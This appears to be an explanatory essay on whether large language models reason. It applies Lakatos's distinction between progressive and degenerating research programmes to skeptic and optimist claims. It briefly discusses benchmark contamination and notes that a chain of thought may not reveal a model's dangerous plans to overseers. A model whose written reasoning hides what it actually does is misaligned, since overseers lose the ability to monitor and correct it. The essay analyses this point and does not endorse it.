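# When a claim about machine reasoning becomes unfalsifiable or degenerating

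## What do skeptics and optimists claim about reasoning in language models?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from an enormous body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People use them to draft letters and write software, and in 2026 mathematicians used them to settle problems that had been open for decades. Researchers disagree about whether the models reason when they do such things. Skeptics hold the pattern-matcher position, which is that the models produce answers by recombining statistical patterns in their training data and that this is not reasoning. Optimists hold that the models do reason, and that scale and further training will extend this to nearly all intellectual tasks.

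### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

Language models process text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Suppose the training text contains the words "The baker filled six trays with eight rolls". The network receives everything up to and including "eight" and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as "rolls", "loaves" and, with a lower probability, "hundred". If it gave "rolls" probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The training software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent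 experts, this first stage of training runs through billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The result is called a base model. It writes by picking a token according to its own probabilities, adding it to the text and running again on the result.

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a column in the magazine The Argument, the writer typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small base model from 2019. GPT-2 continued the sentence with an invented person, "the first president ever to resign under fire". In ordinary prose, a phrase like the one the writer typed is seldom followed by just a name.

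So developers train the base model further. They show it instructions paired with good replies. They also ask people to compare replies, and reward the model for the kind people prefer. On tasks where software can check the result, chiefly mathematics and code, they reward correct results directly. The Argument's columnist thinks these later stages matter so much that "it predicts the next word" now misleads the public about what the products are. Skeptics and optimists agree that after this training the network still outputs a probability for each possible next token, and that the training has changed which tokens get the high probabilities.

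The chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer, came into use in 2022. Researchers found that models did better at simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained worked examples or just asked for step-by-step thinking. Their paper left it as "an open question" whether the network was really reasoning. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) points out that the paper's title nevertheless says the technique "Elicits Reasoning".

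Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought without being prompted to. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual training procedure. The model receives a question, writes intermediate tokens and then gives its answer in a marked place. A separate program checks the answer, and the training software adjusts the model's weights to make sequences with correct answers more probable and sequences with wrong answers less probable. Usually nothing checks the intermediate tokens, and Kambhampati and colleagues base much of their skepticism on this.

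Even so, the effect of a chain of thought can be striking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer with some ingenuity. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checked them against the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

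The extra text might help for a theoretical reason. One pass through a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current models, performs a fixed number of operations in sequence, however hard the question. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network cannot extend a pass partway through when a question needs more computation. Writing tokens gets around this limit, because each pass can read what earlier passes wrote. In an idealized analysis, a transformer that may write t tokens before answering can simulate any t-step computation of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This result concerns what a chain of thought makes possible, and researchers still dispute what trained models actually do with theirs.

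### Four things that "it reasons" can mean

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, went through the definitions in research on language technology and concluded that what people mean by the word "is not clear at all". At least four meanings are in circulation:

1. *Accuracy*: the model gets right answers to problems that are new to it.
2. *Robustness*: it goes on getting them when someone rewords the problem, changes the numbers or adds an irrelevant detail.
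3. *Process*: it reaches its answers by internal steps of the right kind. For Nwadike and colleagues, the right kind is a search, in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on what the earlier steps turned up.
4. *Understanding*: the model grasps what its words refer to. Philosophers often call the missing connection between words and world a lack of grounding.

A schoolbook problem is enough to distinguish these claims. A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19. How many rolls are left? The answer is 6 × 8 − 19 = 29.

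A program that has learned only one rule from schoolbooks, to multiply the first two numbers and subtract the third, can be accurate on some problems without being robust. It can work out how many rolls are left when a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 19, and it can solve any problem with the same wording and different figures. But if the problem says that the baker sold 19 rolls after filling 6 trays with 8 rolls each, the program computes 19 × 6 − 8 and reports 106 rolls instead of 29.

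A program with ten thousand such rules and a good method of choosing among them may still give correct answers under every rewording that anyone thinks to try. A skeptic will still object to how it reaches them, though at some point the skeptic should explain what a good enough method of choosing would lack. A clear written solution doesn't settle the question either, since a system could print "6 × 8 = 48, 48 − 19 = 29" after reaching 29 by some other route.

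A third program translates each sentence into an equation and solves it by the rules of arithmetic. Its process is sound, but it fails on understanding because it would treat "blorps" exactly as it treats "rolls" and has no information about what either word means. A tired baker can fail in the opposite way. She knows rolls well and sets the problem up correctly, but she forgets to borrow in the subtraction and says 39.

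Much of the quarrel about machine reasoning consists of one party offering evidence about accuracy and the other replying about process or understanding.

### The two positions at their strongest

A careful skeptic accepts that the models succeed. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine for *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that "we are in wondrous times" when discussing an OpenAI model that had solved a famous open problem in geometry, but he disputes how such successes are explained. He thinks the models perform "approximate retrieval", meaning that they have absorbed a vast number of worked solutions and stitch together something plausible from the ones nearest to the problem. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," he said. On this account, the chain of thought helps the way mumbling to oneself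 helps jog the memory. It fills the model's input with related material, which makes a good continuation more probable whether or not the text makes sense. This would also explain why the models improve fastest in mathematics and programming, where a checker can sort good solutions from bad and supply a clean training signal.

Højer gives the same position a mathematical form. He describes language models as "statistical pattern matchers" and treats a model as a function κ that takes a text x and returns a list of probabilities, κ(· | x), for the next token. Let t be a change that leaves the logic of x alone, such as turning the baker's rolls into buns. A system that respected logic would satisfy

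TV(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

for some very small ε. Here TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two lists give to any one set of tokens. Training does not enforce this condition. The penalty rewards agreement with the statistics of the data, so the model will be consistent where the data happen to make it so, with no guarantee elsewhere. Højer adds that measuring ε would only show how stable the function is. Robustness, then, would not be enough for him; he wants a logical process, and he sees nothing in the design of the models that supplies one.

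Optimists answer that a training objective does not determine the mechanism a model uses to meet it. No network has room to store the answer to every possible sum, and the most efficient way to predict the answers may well be to learn to add. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI makes as strong a claim as anyone about the process by which models reach their answers. Discussing the geometry proof, he told Quanta Magazine, "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would."

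The optimists' other claim is about the future. It rests on scaling laws, which are regular relations between the computation used to train a model and how well the model performs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was among the first to document the pattern. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that as developers add computation and widen the training, models become "predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill" that anyone can measure. He argues that if the pattern continues, AI will be better than people at essentially everything within a few years, though he grants that the continuation "is not certain". In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that one or two more years of the same trend would probably be enough to produce what he calls "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". These claims are about accuracy over an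 ever wider range of tasks, so one could accept them all and still agree with Højer about process.

Skeptics and optimists each disagree among themselves about what they are claiming. Emily Bender and her co-authors, who called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, focused mainly on understanding. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, cares more about reliability and breadth. When a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, Marcus called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but doubted that the method would carry over to fields without formal proof (Marcus, 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). Optimists differ over dates and over how human the process is, and Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for a different network design.

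The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos called the central claims that supporters of a research programme refuse to give up, whatever else they revise, its hard core. The skeptics' hard core is that a model's successes come from regularities in its training text, and that producing text that looks like reasoning is not evidence of any further ability. The optimists' hard core is that large enough training runs produce a general ability to solve problems, that models already have this ability to some degree, and that almost no intellectual task will permanently remain too hard for them.

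Some researchers deny that a model must be either imitating or reasoning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, argue that a model which imitates thinking aloud, tests the resulting steps and revises them is doing a real but brittle kind of reasoning, even though it lacks grounding and common sense. They think the comparison to parrots suited early models but does not suit these. According to *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people also seem to rely on pattern matching in everyday causal reasoning, because it works well on the problems they usually meet. If that is right, showing that a model matches patterns is not enough to show that it fails to reason, and a skeptic also has to specify which patterns it matches and how.

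### Contamination

Contamination, the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, complicates nearly all evidence from test scores. Developers gather training text from across the internet, which includes tests. If the model trained on a web page containing the baker problem and its solution, the answer 29 may show only that the model recalled the solution.

Nwadike and colleagues separate this from a milder case, in which the model has seen many questions of the same type but never the test question itself. A model that has seen three such problems may have to work out the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may need to do little more than repeat a familiar method. Paraphrases and near-copies of test questions also distort scores. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes experiments in which training on altered versions of test questions raised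 scores almost as much as training on clean examples from the same field. It also recounts an older test in which the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, went into a "cliff like decline" on medium and hard competition problems that appeared after its training data ended.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of reasoning when the question may have leaked. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that a system that reasons would solve a certain problem 90 percent of the time, and a mere pattern matcher 20 percent of the time. A correct answer is then 4.5 times as likely from the reasoner, and someone who began with even odds should now be 82 percent confident that the system reasons. But if there is a 50 percent chance that the question leaked, and either system would answer a leaked question correctly 95 percent of the time, the ratio drops to about 1.6 and the confidence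 to 62 percent.

Outsiders can't easily establish how often test questions leak into training data, because companies seldom publish that data. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a skeptical work, cites an experiment in which some commercial models could correctly guess incorrect answer options that the testers had hidden, which is difficult to explain unless the models had been trained on the questions. It accepts that many high scores may be uncontaminated but argues that one can rarely be sure. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reported that the problem had worsened sharply within a month and now affected base models. Researchers can guard against leaked questions by writing new problems after a model's training has ended, keeping tests secret, or varying the names and numbers in old questions.

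### Why the answer matters

Testers can try a model on only a sample of the tasks people will give it, and how far they can extrapolate from its score depends on how the model produced its answers. If it has a general ability to reason, success on hard problems in one field is some reason to expect success in another. If it retrieves and recombines patterns from its training data, its performance should depend on what that data covers, and may collapse on a task that looks easy to a person but is unusual. In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes that robust, general reasoning would strengthen the case that the models are a step towards "trustworthy general intelligence", while reliance on memorized patterns would weaken it.

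Underestimating and overestimating the models can both do harm. Kempt and Lavie worry that people who think of the models as parrots will underestimate them, and so be more exposed to the risks and less inclined to demand regulation. Kambhampati and colleagues worry about false confidence, especially in users who read a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its answer. This matters for safety because overseers can't rely on the chain of thought to reveal a dangerous plan unless the text is related to what the model does next.

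Bubeck finds it more productive to ask what the models can do than to argue over why they can do it. He has a point where someone can check each result, since a proof that passes a proof checker is correct however the model found it. But Mitchell argues in Quanta Magazine that people need "the right answer for the right reason" if they are to trust the models. Her point matters most where checking is slow or impossible, as with medical advice or a program that acts for days without supervision. In such cases people must rely on predictions of how the system will behave in untested situations, and skeptics and optimists make different predictions.

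## What makes a research programme progressive or degenerating?

Since skeptics and optimists expect different things of the same models, one could try to settle their dispute by running the tests and dropping whichever position fails. Karl Popper built his account of science on roughly that idea, reasoning that a single observation can contradict a general law, although no number of them can prove it. In 1934 he proposed that a theory is scientific if its supporters will specify beforehand an observation that would make them give it up, and unscientific if they refuse. In *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, Lakatos (1978) asks what conceivable event would make a Marxist abandon Marxism, then points out that some Newtonian physicists would have been just as much at a loss if asked the same thing about Newton's theory.

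### Why a failed prediction does not identify the mistake

The French physicist Pierre Duhem had seen the difficulty by 1906. A theory hardly ever yields a prediction by itself. Nobody can work out from Newton's laws alone where Mars will be tonight. An astronomer has to add the masses, positions and speeds of the planets, the assumption that no other large body is near, and a theory of how air and lenses bend light. Doerig, Sommers and colleagues (2022), in *The neuroconnectionist research programme*, set out the logic with T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary hypotheses and O for the observation that they jointly predict:

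If T and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then O.
Not O.
Therefore T is false, or A₁ is false, or A₂ is false, …, or Aₙ is false.

A failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions used with it is wrong. Suppose a skeptic predicts that a model that can solve a problem about a baker's rolls will fail when the rolls become anvils. The prediction assumes that the new version is not in the training data, that no near copy is either, and that the change is too large for recombined patterns to cover. If the model succeeds, the skeptic can give up any one of these assumptions and still hold that the model only matches patterns. An optimist who predicted success and saw a failure could blame an ambiguous question, too little room for a chain of thought, or a model that was slightly too small. Some of these excuses will be true, but logic alone can't show which.

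The observation is open to doubt as well. Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, imagines that the radio observatory at Jodrell Bank tracks some distant planets and gets positions that contradict the best theory of gravity. The astronomers have never seen these planets. They inferred the positions from radio signals, using a theory of radio waves, and they could just as well conclude that that theory is mistaken. Similarly, reading a test score as a measure of reasoning requires some theory of what the test measures.

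Popper knew all this, and he had rules against rescuing a theory with convenient excuses. But scientists have often ignored a contradiction and turned out to be right. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over a year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that no one detected this shift until 1838, almost three centuries after Copernicus published his theory. By then astronomers had long accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun. It would have been a mistake to require them to drop his theory at the first contradiction.

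### Lakatos's answer

Lakatos, who worked in Popper's department at the London School of Economics, proposed letting scientists make excuses for their theories but setting standards for those excuses. He developed the proposal most fully in a 1970 essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, which he edited with Musgrave.

A research programme, in this account, has a hard core and a protective belt. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The belt was everything else an astronomer needed to make a prediction. A programme also has two kinds of working rule. The negative heuristic is the rule that when a prediction fails, scientists should change the belt rather than the core. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out plan for developing the belt.

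Newton's work is an example of such a plan. He began with a single planet, treated as a point, going round a fixed Sun. His third law ruled that out, since the planet must pull on the Sun too, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Then he added more planets, at first without any pull between them. He replaced the points with balls, set the balls spinning, and allowed the planets to disturb one another. He started comparing the results anxiously with the data only at about this stage. He knew that each early model was false and roughly what would replace it.

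Lakatos judges a research programme by the whole series of theories it produces, in which each theory adds to or reinterprets the one before it to deal with some failure. The series is theoretically progressive if each new theory keeps the content of its predecessor that has survived testing and also predicts some novel fact. It is empirically progressive if observation or experiment later confirms some of those predictions. Anyone can check the first condition at once by working out what the new theory implies, but checking the second may take years. A series that meets both conditions is progressive, and any other is degenerating. Lakatos relaxes the second condition a little, in that every new theory must add content but confirmation need only come "intermittently".

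For Lakatos, a test involves at least two competing theories and an experiment. A new theory T′ replaces an older theory T only when it explains what T explained, predicts things that T made improbable or impossible, and turns out to be right about some of them. Until such a rival appears, a result that contradicts T is an anomaly, and every theory has plenty of those.

Lakatos distinguishes three kinds of bad repair. An ad hoc₁ repair predicts nothing new. A skeptic makes this kind by answering every success of a model with "it must have been in the training data" and drawing no further consequence from that. An ad hoc₂ repair makes new predictions, but none of them come true. An optimist who blames a failure on the model's size and predicts that the next, larger model will succeed has made an ad hoc₂ repair if that model fails too. An ad hoc₃ repair makes new predictions and some are confirmed,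 but it patches the theory with whatever fits instead of following the programme's plan. Lakatos's example is the formula for heat radiation that Max Planck published in 1900. Lakatos thought that much of the social psychology of his day consisted of such patches, with statistics to give an appearance of progress. In ordinary usage, an ad hoc repair is one that removes a failure without predicting anything new that observers then confirm, which covers ad hoc₁ and ad hoc₂.

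"Degenerating" therefore does not mean the same as "unfalsifiable". A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Newton's hard core, taken alone, came close to that, and his programme was among the most progressive in history. Conversely, every theory in a degenerating series may be falsifiable. Lakatos thought this had happened to Marxism, which boldly predicted that workers in capitalist countries would grow poorer and that revolution would come first in the most industrialized ones. When neither happened, Marxists supplied explanations afterwards. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos, a Stalinist in his youth, wanted a criterion that would put Soviet Marxism outside science. So the fact that his criterion does so is not much evidence in its favour.)

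The distinction between unfalsifiable claims and degenerating programmes also applies to machine reasoning. A skeptic who holds that nothing a computer prints could ever be evidence of reasoning has an unfalsifiable view. If a skeptic instead names a task that models will never manage, and names a harder one each time they manage it, each claim is falsifiable but the series is degenerating. An optimist who believes that some future model will handle every intellectual task, but gives no date, can't be refuted. One who gives a date and moves it back every year makes predictions that can be refuted, but none of them has come true. Whether a claim is unfalsifiable depends on what it rules out, while judging whether a programme is degenerating requires looking at its record.

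### Neptune, Vulcan and chlorine

By the 1840s Uranus had strayed noticeably from the path astronomers had calculated for it. Some wondered whether Newton's law of gravitation might fail at such distances. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge instead gave up an auxiliary hypothesis, that no large planet lay beyond Uranus. Working independently, they used the errors to calculate where an unseen planet would have to be. On 23 September 1846 Johann Galle searched at the Berlin Observatory and found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had given him.

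Positing Neptune to explain the irregularities in Uranus's orbit is the standard example of a good repair. It saved the hard core, but it also predicted where a new planet would appear on a particular night, and without Newton's law nobody had a reason to expect anything there. Planets keep to a narrow band that runs 360 degrees around the sky, so a random guess along the band would come within a degree of the planet about once in 180 tries. The success involved some luck, because Adams and Le Verrier had both assumed the planet was much farther from the Sun than it is, and the orbits they calculated for it were well off.

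Le Verrier then tried the same approach with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, and in 1859 he reported that it was shifting faster than predicted. He calculated the excess as 38 seconds of arc per century, and later calculations put it at 43. A second of arc is 1/3600 of a degree. He suggested that the cause was an unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the face of the Sun, Le Verrier believed him, and the supposed planet was named Vulcan. Observers searched for it for decades, especially during eclipses, when the sky near the Sun is dark enough, but they never confirmed a sighting. Other astronomers proposed rings of small bodies, and later dust. In 1915 Albert Einstein derived the 43 seconds from his general theory of relativity, without any extra matter.

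Before anyone searched for the proposed planets, the repairs for Uranus and Mercury had the same form, and the same man had proposed both. Each was theoretically progressive. They differ only in what observers found, so Vulcan was ad hoc₂ and Neptune was not. One therefore can't tell a good excuse from a bad one by how it sounds. It was reasonable to propose Vulcan, but it would have been unreasonable to keep proposing smaller and fainter bodies, each just beyond the reach of the latest search. Lakatos used to tell his students a similar, invented story. A planet strays from its predicted orbit, and a Newtonian proposes an unseen planet, fails to find it, proposes that a cloud of dust hides it, and sends up a satellite to look for the dust. Lakatos counted the story as a success for Newton because each proposal could be tested and some of them succeeded.

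The third case took a century. In 1815 the English physician William Prout claimed, in an anonymous paper, that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen, because all atoms are built out of hydrogen atoms. Many measured weights did not fit, most notoriously that of chlorine, at about 35.5. Prout's supporters replied that the samples must be impure, and they made good progress in improving purification methods, but chlorine's measured weight did not change. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, after very careful measurements, declared the hypothesis unfounded. The Swiss chemist Marignac immediately replied that Stas's experiments were exact but the methods behind them might still be imperfect, an objection that could be made to any result.

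William Crookes did better in 1886. He suggested that some of the measured weights were averages over atoms of different weights, and he proposed new ways of separating the atoms. The separations were a failure, though the suggestion was right. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school, and Frederick Soddy in particular, worked out that an element can have several forms, called isotopes, which behave alike in chemical reactions and differ in weight. Natural chlorine is a mixture, with about three atoms of weight 35 for every one of weight 37, and

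(3 × 35 + 37) / 4 = 35.5.

The chemists had assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. That auxiliary hypothesis was false, and no amount of chemical purification would have revealed the error.

Lakatos concluded that there had never been a reason to eliminate Prout's programme, which seems too generous. Research on radioactivity rescued the programme, but that research owed little to Prout's followers and changed what "pure element" means. Heavier atoms also turned out not to be made of hydrogen atoms, though they do contain hydrogen's nucleus, the proton. A chemist who gave the programme poor odds in 1890 would have read the record correctly. Lakatos also tidied up the history. In his version, Prout knew there were many anomalies and blamed impurities. The real Prout, as acknowledged in a footnote in Lakatos and Musgrave, denied that there were any anomalies and gave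 the weight of chlorine as exactly 36.

### What counts as a novel prediction?

This scheme depends on what "novel" means. Lakatos first took it to mean new in time, so a novel fact was one that nobody knew yet or that accepted ideas made improbable. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century when Einstein explained it, so by this definition the explanation didn't count in favour of general relativity, a conclusion hardly any physicist would accept.

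In 1973 Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact can still count as novel for a programme if no rival predicts it and the programme was not designed to explain it. Lakatos accepted this amendment. John Worrall, another of Lakatos's students, made the idea more exact by asking which facts the theorist used in constructing the theory. Suppose a theory says that two quantities lie on a straight line, y = ax + b, but leaves a and b open. Two measurements fix a and b. The line will then pass through those two points whether or not the theory is true, so they are no evidence for the theory. A third measurement is a real test, even if it was made long before the theory was proposed. Worrall grants that if one already accepts that the relationship is linear, the first two measurements show which line it is.

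Worrall supported this with a case from optics. In 1819 a committee of the French Academy was judging Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light. One member, Siméon Poisson, had deduced from the theory that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a small disc, and an experiment showed the spot. Worrall found from the committee's report that it had given the spot no more weight than the fringes at the edge of an ordinary shadow, which everyone already knew about but which Fresnel had not used to set up his theory. Popular histories nonetheless treat the surprising appearance of the spot as the turning point.

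Worrall's version is also easier to apply than one that depends on a theorist's purposes. Einstein did have Mercury in mind, since in 1913 he and Michele Besso tested an earlier version of his theory on it and got 18 seconds of arc instead of 43. People could argue about whether he "designed" the final theory to do better, but anyone can check the equations and see that they contain no adjustable number that he set by looking at Mercury's orbit.

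When a theory is too loose to have equations to check, it matters whether its predictions came before the results. If someone explains in 2026 why models failed at certain puzzles in 2023, outsiders can't tell how far the failures shaped the explanation, and the person offering it may not know either. A theory that fits the facts it was built from is contaminated in the same way as a model that passes a test it was trained on. The precaution is also the same, which is to use questions whose answers did not exist when the theory was proposed or the model was trained. A prediction isn't valuable because it came first, but its timing is good evidence that the results didn't shape the theory.

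### Can the criteria tell anyone to give up?

Paul Feyerabend, a close friend of Lakatos, thought that Lakatos's criteria could not tell scientists when to abandon a programme. If confirmation need only come intermittently, defenders of a programme with nothing to show can always ask for more time. *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes* (Branahl, 2024) quotes him asking, "why not wait a bit longer?" Feyerabend argued that if a verdict of "degenerating" obliged scientists to stop, it would have ended programmes that later recovered, as Prout's did. But if the verdict doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, it is hard to see how the method differs from having no rules.

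Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, and that people may keep working on a degenerating programme as long as they admit that it is degenerating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a police force that can call people criminals but can never arrest anyone, and regards the dilemma as still open. It also gives an embarrassing example from 1974, when Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, argued that the attempt to explain group differences in IQ scores by environment was a degenerating programme. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen massively between generations within the same populations. Heredity could not explain the rise, and the environmental programme was suddenly ahead.

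Feyerabend was right that no formula determines when to abandon a research programme. Judging whether a programme is progressive or degenerating can still be useful, even if the judgment doesn't settle whether to abandon it. Someone who must decide today how far to trust a system, or which of two forecasts to plan around, needs to know how the competing positions are doing now, and can change course if the record changes. Forecasters also often set the time limit themselves, for example by predicting that something will happen by the end of 2027.

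Branahl proposes a third verdict, "stagnant", for programmes that deserve patience. He has in mind fundamental physics, where a decisive experiment may cost more than any government will pay. To qualify, a programme must have gone so long without confirmation that its own members see a problem, and it must have no promising rival. Something outside its control, such as the limits of current instruments, must be holding it back, and its theoretical work must be too valuable to abandon. Neither side of the dispute over machine reasoning qualifies, because each has a promising rival and new models and tests arrive every few weeks.

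The American philosopher Larry Laudan objected to separating science from pseudoscience at all. He pointed out in 1983 that believers in a flat Earth are scientific by Popper's criterion, since their claims are falsifiable and indeed false. He thought that "pseudoscience" was mainly a term of abuse, and that one should ask instead how good the evidence for a claim is. He had argued earlier, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), that science progresses by solving problems, which can include explaining a well-known fact or clearing up a confusion, even if no new prediction results.

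We can accept much of this without giving up Lakatos's criteria. We lose nothing by dropping the word "pseudoscience" and still asking whether a series of theories has made any confirmed predictions, which is one way of asking how good the evidence is. Under Zahar's amendment, theories already get credit for explaining known facts. Lakatos's criteria do not account well for Laudan's point about confusion, which matters here because "reasoning" has at least four meanings. A skeptic who said exactly what a model would have to do to reason would have made progress, even before anyone ran a test.

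A more practical difficulty is deciding what belongs to the hard core. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, notes that Lakatos himself thought one could identify it only with hindsight, and that without clear rules a historian can include or omit whatever suits the verdict. Allan also discusses Alan Musgrave's argument that Newton's followers never decided to treat his laws as untouchable. They sometimes proposed changes. In 1894, for example, Asaph Hall suggested that Mercury's orbit would come out right if gravity weakened with distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Allan suggests a better reason why the law mostly survived. An influence that spreads evenly from a point covers a sphere of area 4πr², so it thins out as 1/r², as light does. This explains an exponent of 2, but there is no such explanation for 2.00000016. On this view, people have a good reason to protect a core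 claim, because it explains a lot and would explain less if they adjusted it.

In an ongoing dispute, the remedy is to define a programme's core from its proponents' own writing before looking at the results. If the proponents disagree, each version of the core needs its own record of successes and failures. One skeptic's correct prediction of brittle performance doesn't count as a success for another who has only denied that models understand words.

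### An application to neural networks

Doerig and colleagues have applied the scheme to the question of whether artificial neural networks are good models of the brain. The core of their programme, which they call neuroconnectionism, is that the brain's computations are best understood by building such networks and varying their design, training data, goals and learning rules. The belt consists of particular hypotheses, such as that a certain type of image-recognition network works like human vision. Critics had pointed out that a network can misidentify an image after tiny changes that would not mislead a person. Doerig and colleagues treat such failures as "signposts" towards better models, not "roadblocks".

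There is real evidence that the programme of modelling animal vision with neural networks is progressive, because it has made novel predictions that were confirmed. Researchers used networks to design artificial images that would make chosen neurons in an animal's brain fire harder than any natural image did, and the neurons did so. In another study, researchers used a network trained to recognize objects to derive a way of arranging all objects along a few dimensions. The arrangement matched the responses of cells in a region of the macaque brain, including patches where nobody had found any pattern before.

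Other parts of the case are weaker. Some repairs mainly brought the models into line with what neuroscientists already knew, such as adding the feedback connections that real brains have. To the charge that networks cannot handle symbols as people do, the paper replies that in principle a network can implement any symbolic system. That is true, but if networks can imitate anything, no discovery about the brain could show that they are the wrong tool, so the reply protects the core only by excluding nothing. The paper also reports that networks that were better at recognizing objects used to be better at predicting brain activity, but that this had stopped being true. Its verdict, "highly progressive", comes from researchers judging their own field. The scheme did not prevent them from reaching a favourable verdict, but it does let a reader separate the predictions from the accommodations.

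### Five questions

The same can be done with any claim about machine reasoning, from either side, by asking five things about it.

1. *What is the core claim?* It should be in its holder's own words, with "reasoning" taken in one sense throughout.
2. *What does it forbid?* There should be some result, described well enough for a stranger to recognize it, that would count against the claim together with its stated auxiliary hypotheses.
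3. *Did its holder say so beforehand?* A dated prediction is best. Failing that, the fact should at least have played no part in shaping the claim.
4. *Did the rival position expect something else?* If skeptics and optimists both expected a result, it favours neither, however impressive it is. (Bayesians put a number on this by comparing how probable each side made the result.)
5. *After a failure, did the repair predict anything new, and was the prediction right?* Le Verrier's first planet passes on both counts. His second passes only on the first.

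## When does each position stop being testable?

The skeptics' claim is the first to run into trouble when someone asks what results it rules out. Their best-known phrase, "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means random), comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". People have since repeated the phrase, often to make quite different claims.

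### Seven claims under one name

At least seven claims go by the name. The crudest is that a model is a table of counts, which records how often each token followed each run of tokens in the training text and then replays the odds. Statisticians call such a process a Markov chain. Strictly speaking, any model that reads a limited stretch of text is a Markov chain, because its next token depends on that stretch and on nothing earlier. But it can't be a table of counts. GPT-2 chose among 50,257 tokens and read up to 1,024 of them at a time, so the number of possible full-length inputs was

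50,257^1,024 ≈ 10^4,814.

The claim that a language model only looks up word sequences in a table is testable, and evidence has refuted it. Even five-token sequences number about 3 × 10^23, and all the text in the world contains only a tiny fraction of them. A table has no entry for a long sentence that nobody has written before, so its predictions have to rely on the last few words. That is why the language models of 2010 became incoherent within a line or two.

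Evidence can also refute the claim that a model's competence is a surface effect of training and will collapse when questions stop resembling the training data. Skeptics need this version of their position most, because users can predict from it where a model will fail.

Two further claims can't be tested because they depend on how reasoning is defined. One is that reasoning is a social practice in which people give each other reasons and answer for what they say. On this view, a model doesn't reason, however good its arguments are, because nobody can hold it accountable for them. Philosophers of language have defended views of this kind with some care. The other claim is that reasoning requires consciousness, a soul or something else that no computation could supply. Few of the serious critics hold it.

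The remaining three claims shift between evidence and definition, depending on what their holders do when challenged:

- *Models lack the internal operations that reasoning requires*, such as going back over a step or working out what would follow if a premise were false. This is testable as soon as a skeptic names the operations. Marcus has named some, since he thinks that reasoning needs explicit symbols and variables, and Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval" is also a claim about process that investigators can check. It becomes a definition if, whenever somebody finds the operation inside a model, the skeptic replies that it isn't the real thing.
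- *Models cannot change their beliefs*, because their weights stay fixed after training. Yet if a user mentions that a meeting has moved to Thursday, the model plans for Thursday. GPT-3 could already pick up new information from its prompt in 2020, the year before the parrot paper. A skeptic may answer that only a change in the weights counts as updating, but that is a new claim, and a less interesting one.
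- *Models pursue no goals*, and reasoning is always for the sake of something. This is plausible for a base model. When an agent spends a day repairing a program, dropping one approach and trying another, a skeptic has to explain what a goal would be if this isn't one.

The phrase "stochastic parrot" covers all seven claims, so a person who loses the argument about one can keep using the phrase to mean another, quite possibly without noticing. Linguists, safety researchers and critics of the technology industry can also agree that models are stochastic parrots while disagreeing about what they will be able to do next year.

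### The octopus and the sum

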